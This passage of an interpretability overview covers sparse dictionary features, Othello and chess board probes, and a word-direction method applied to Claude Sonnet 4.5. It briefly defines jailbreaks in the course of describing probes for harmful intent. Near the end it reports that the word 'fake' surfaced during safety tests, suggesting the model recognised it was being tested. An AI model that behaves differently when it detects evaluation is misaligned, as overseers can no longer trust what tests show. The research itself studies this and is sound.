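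Other researchers have found the board representation fragile, especially when different boards allow the same legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers an explanation. Training directly rewards information that helps predict the next move. If a disc doesn't affect any legal move this turn, the network learns its owner only indirectly, for instance because the information will help on a later turn. The network should therefore represent such squares less well, and the paper reports statistically significant support for the role of this direct reward. The network probably tracks some of the 64 squares better than others, though "the network represents the board" is still a good summary.

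### Scoring dictionaries against the board

Researchers can also use Othello and chess to test how well a sparse dictionary recovers features without being given a list, because the true board is known. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), using Othello-GPT and a similar network trained on the text of 16 million human chess games. For each network, they trained more than 500 dictionaries on the activations after the sixth layer.

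Their list of board facts covered every kind of piece on every square, or 768 facts for chess and 128 for Othello. For each fact they looked for the feature that detected it best, using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage is the average of these best scores. A dictionary gets 1 if it has a perfect detector for every fact.

The other measure, board reconstruction, can use several features to identify one fact. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that was at least 95% precise for some fact. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its features was active, and calculated F1 for the whole board.

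Suppose one feature detects a knight on f3 in the opening, another in the middlegame and a third in the endgame. If each is always right when active and covers a third of the cases, each has an F1 of 0.5. The knight's position adds only 0.5 to the coverage total, although the three features together reconstruct it perfectly.

The best results show a similar pattern:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
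|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries recovered most of the board without a predefined list of features, but a typical fact about the board had no single feature that matched it well. Linear probes scored almost perfectly on the same activations, so the information was linearly decodable, and the dictionaries either divided it up differently or missed it.

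A stricter criterion can make the result look much worse. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) cites a research report in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The two findings need not conflict, because a dictionary can reconstruct a board well from partial detectors even if it contains few complete ones. The dictionaries may also have differed in quality.

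Karvonen and colleagues scored each chess concept, such as pins, separately and found that coverage varied widely. They also found features that detected a pin or a threat to a queen anywhere on the board. Many other features only detected surface details, such as a particular symbol in the game's text.

Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well on the usual measures, which are how many features are active and how well the network works with the reconstructed activations. The larger dictionaries did better on coverage and board reconstruction, which rely on known facts about the board. Researchers who study language models usually have only the first kind of measure.

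Even when a game has a rulebook, people choose which features to list, so a clear and useful feature is not counted if nobody thought to include it. The wording of the features also affects the results. Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before White's moves, because the features mostly described "my" pieces. If they had mixed both players' turns in Othello, a perfect detector for "my disc on c4" would have been wrong about half the time as a detector for "black disc on c4".

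### Labels without a rulebook

For a language model, the usual procedure starts with the dictionary and looks for names afterwards. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a common version:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages where a feature is active to varying degrees.
2. Ask another language model to describe what those passages have in common.
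3. Test the description by asking a language model to use it in a matching task.

This works at a scale people couldn't manage by hand, but the description only summarizes examples. In chess, a program can find every square where a label applies, which is how Lin and colleagues discovered that their mate-threat feature misses most mate threats. A similar gap in a language model's feature is much harder to discover, because no program can list every passage about, say, scientific fame.

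In a 2025 report on their dictionary research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the basic problem as the lack of a "ground truth" for a language model's features. As a simple check, they suggest typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website that displays dictionary features. The active features often have no clear explanation, so the best examples in a paper can make the whole dictionary look better than it is.

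Dictionaries also leave out part of the activations. Leask and colleagues trained eight of them on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Three of these show the trend:

| Features in dictionary | Average number active | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its squared error is still 42% as large.

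"Loss recovered" shows how well the model predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Loss is lower when predictions are better. In an invented example, a model's loss is 3.3 normally, 13.3 when zeros replace the layer, and 3.5 when the reconstruction replaces it. The loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. Yet the increase of 0.2 over the normal loss means that the model typically gives the correct next word 18% less probability. The percentage looks high because it is measured against a model that has lost the whole layer. Even a perfect score would not show whether people had labelled the features correctly.

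### Whether a dictionary is complete and unique

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features. According to Leask and colleagues, the set of features would have to be complete and unique for this to happen, and none of the features could split into simpler ones.

The researchers tested for completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already contained similar information, and adding the feature counted it twice.

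Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features. Each larger dictionary the researchers compared added something new, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

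Larger dictionaries can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and represent a blue square with two, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine features, one for every combination, and represent it with one, "blue square". Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combinations, even though they add no new information.

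To look for such combinations in practice, the researchers trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first. It had 2,304 features for describing 49,152 directions, and used about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts with these labels:

- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

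The labels make sense, though the last one shows that a feature can mix meaning with spelling. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model received the labels of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a language model had written both sets of labels, so the test shows only that they are consistent with each other, not that either set describes the activations accurately.

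The second dictionary explained 55% of the variation in the directions, so the listed parts leave out a good deal of "Einstein". The result is strong evidence that many features overlap systematically, but weaker evidence that "German" and "famous people" are the real building blocks. As with Samuel's overlapping mobility terms, one can describe the same network in several ways. For Othello-GPT, a direct comparison showed that "mine" and "theirs" worked better than "black" and "white". One test for "Einstein" would be to weaken only the "German" part and see whether the model's statements about his nationality changed while those about his physics stayed the same.

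The features in a dictionary may also depend on the random initialization of its training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Someone who carefully labels the features in one dictionary could therefore find that some of them are missing from another dictionary trained on the same data.

Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, which is sensible when investigating a particular behaviour. But a list of features then partly reflects the researcher's choice of size, so it can't serve as a neutral inventory of what the model has learned.

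Tests with known answers support these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that dictionaries recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data built from known features. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that dictionaries contain hidden redundancy and that they have features with several unrelated meanings, a problem dictionaries were supposed to solve.

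### Readable features in untrained networks

A good label doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that when a language model writes and scores the labels, a network with random weights can look about as readable as a trained one.

Even with random weights, the activations at a word depend on which word it is, so a dictionary can contain a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The label "the word Tuesday" would be short and accurate, and it would predict the feature's activation on new text. But it would describe the input rather than anything the network had calculated.

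Karvonen and colleagues' board games provide a better control. Board reconstruction easily distinguished the trained chess network from the untrained one, because the text of a chess game doesn't directly state where the pieces stand and a network has to work out their positions. Readability scores lack this safeguard because any feature with a consistent pattern, however simple, can score well. A fairer test for language models would give more weight to labels that a program couldn't apply by looking only at the current word.

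Causal tests also give some protection. If removing a supposed "sarcasm" feature changed how a trained model responded to sarcastic remarks and little else, the feature would clearly be more than a record of the input. Few features have been tested this way, and a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of them.

### Dictionaries against simple probes

A dictionary could be incomplete and still contain the features people need. Smith and colleagues tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in messages to a language model. They trained the probes on some kinds of messages and tested them on new "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a harmful request so that the model will answer it. They expected a probe that used only a few dictionary features to do well, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training messages.

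The dictionary probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations. Smith and colleagues concluded that their dictionaries did not contain the concepts needed for this task, although a useful direction did exist. They suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so the linear probe combined many smaller ones, or that it may have one that the dictionary missed. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on dictionaries a lower priority.

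*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar outcome across many datasets. Dictionary features sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they kept finding promising gains that disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline.

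Sam Marks, whose own work uses dictionaries, objected to the conclusion drawn from such tests. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new kinds of data. The tests also did not use the labels, because a training procedure picked the features without anyone having to understand them. He thinks it is fairer to let people use the labels to decide which features a classifier may use.

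Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. The classifier had learned to rely on gender, so they removed the features that appeared to represent it. This corrected the classifier without examples that separated gender from profession, which a standard probe would have needed. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

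His objection is a good one when it comes to readability. A linear probe for harmful intent, like the AlphaZero probes, tests for a concept that somebody has already chosen, and it can't suggest a new one. Smith and colleagues found that dictionary features quickly exposed accidental patterns in their own training data, though they thought simpler methods could have found them with more time. The negative results weigh against the stronger claim that a dictionary supplies the model's own concepts. If it did, an important concept that a linear probe can detect should usually be easy to build from a few dictionary features.

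### A vocabulary from the model's own words

A language model produces words, so its output vocabulary might supply the missing feature names. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* develops this idea, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published its own summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models*, on 6 July 2026.

The method gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in every layer. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be words or parts of words.) The researchers measured how a small change to the activations h at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

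J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

The model already has a matrix W that turns final activations into a score for each word. Apart from some rescaling, the scores for an earlier layer are therefore

scores = W·J·h

The highest-scoring words are the ones that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Because of the averaging, a word can score highly even when the model isn't about to output it.

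In one example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the top words in successive layers included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied text. The model seems to have calculated the answer in steps, and the method detected both the intermediate result and the final one.

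The researchers also changed the activations. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" scored highly. The researchers then swapped the activations' strengths along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, so that strengths of 3 and 0, for example, would become 0 and 3. They left everything else unchanged, and the model answered "rugby".

Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, the exchange put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. This is a large effect, because the researchers had excluded words that were already in the top ten. Part of the effect follows from the method, which defines each direction by how it affects the model's output.

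A further experiment addresses this problem. The researchers obtained a direction for each concept in a different way, from the model's activations when somebody asks it to talk about that concept. They split this direction into a part that a few word directions could express and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange:

| Direction exchanged | New word reached the top five |
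|---|---|
| Word directions | 88% |
| Part that word directions can express | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The readable part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the concept direction's variation but accounted for most of its effect on the answer. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the word directions in later layers, the remainder no longer affected the answer. This is some of the best evidence that named directions in a language model do what their names suggest, but it covers only what the model can report, and much of what a model does falls outside that.

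Together, the word directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. The method therefore doesn't link most of the variation to words, although variation is a poor measure of importance, as the 6% to 7% figure shows. In roughly the first third of the layers, the top words were mostly meaningless. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, but the researchers describe extensions for some of these.

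Unlike Samuel's KCENT, these names have no definitions, so they give only a rough idea of what the model represents. During safety tests the word "fake" sometimes scored highly, and the researchers took this to mean that the model had recognised the test. Removing such directions did change its behaviour in some cases, but "fake" could also refer to a forged document in the story or an implausible name.

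The model also uses properties that this vocabulary doesn't show. When the researchers asked it to continue a passage about past events, it used the correct tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model must have represented the tense in the first task too, since its continuation depended on it.
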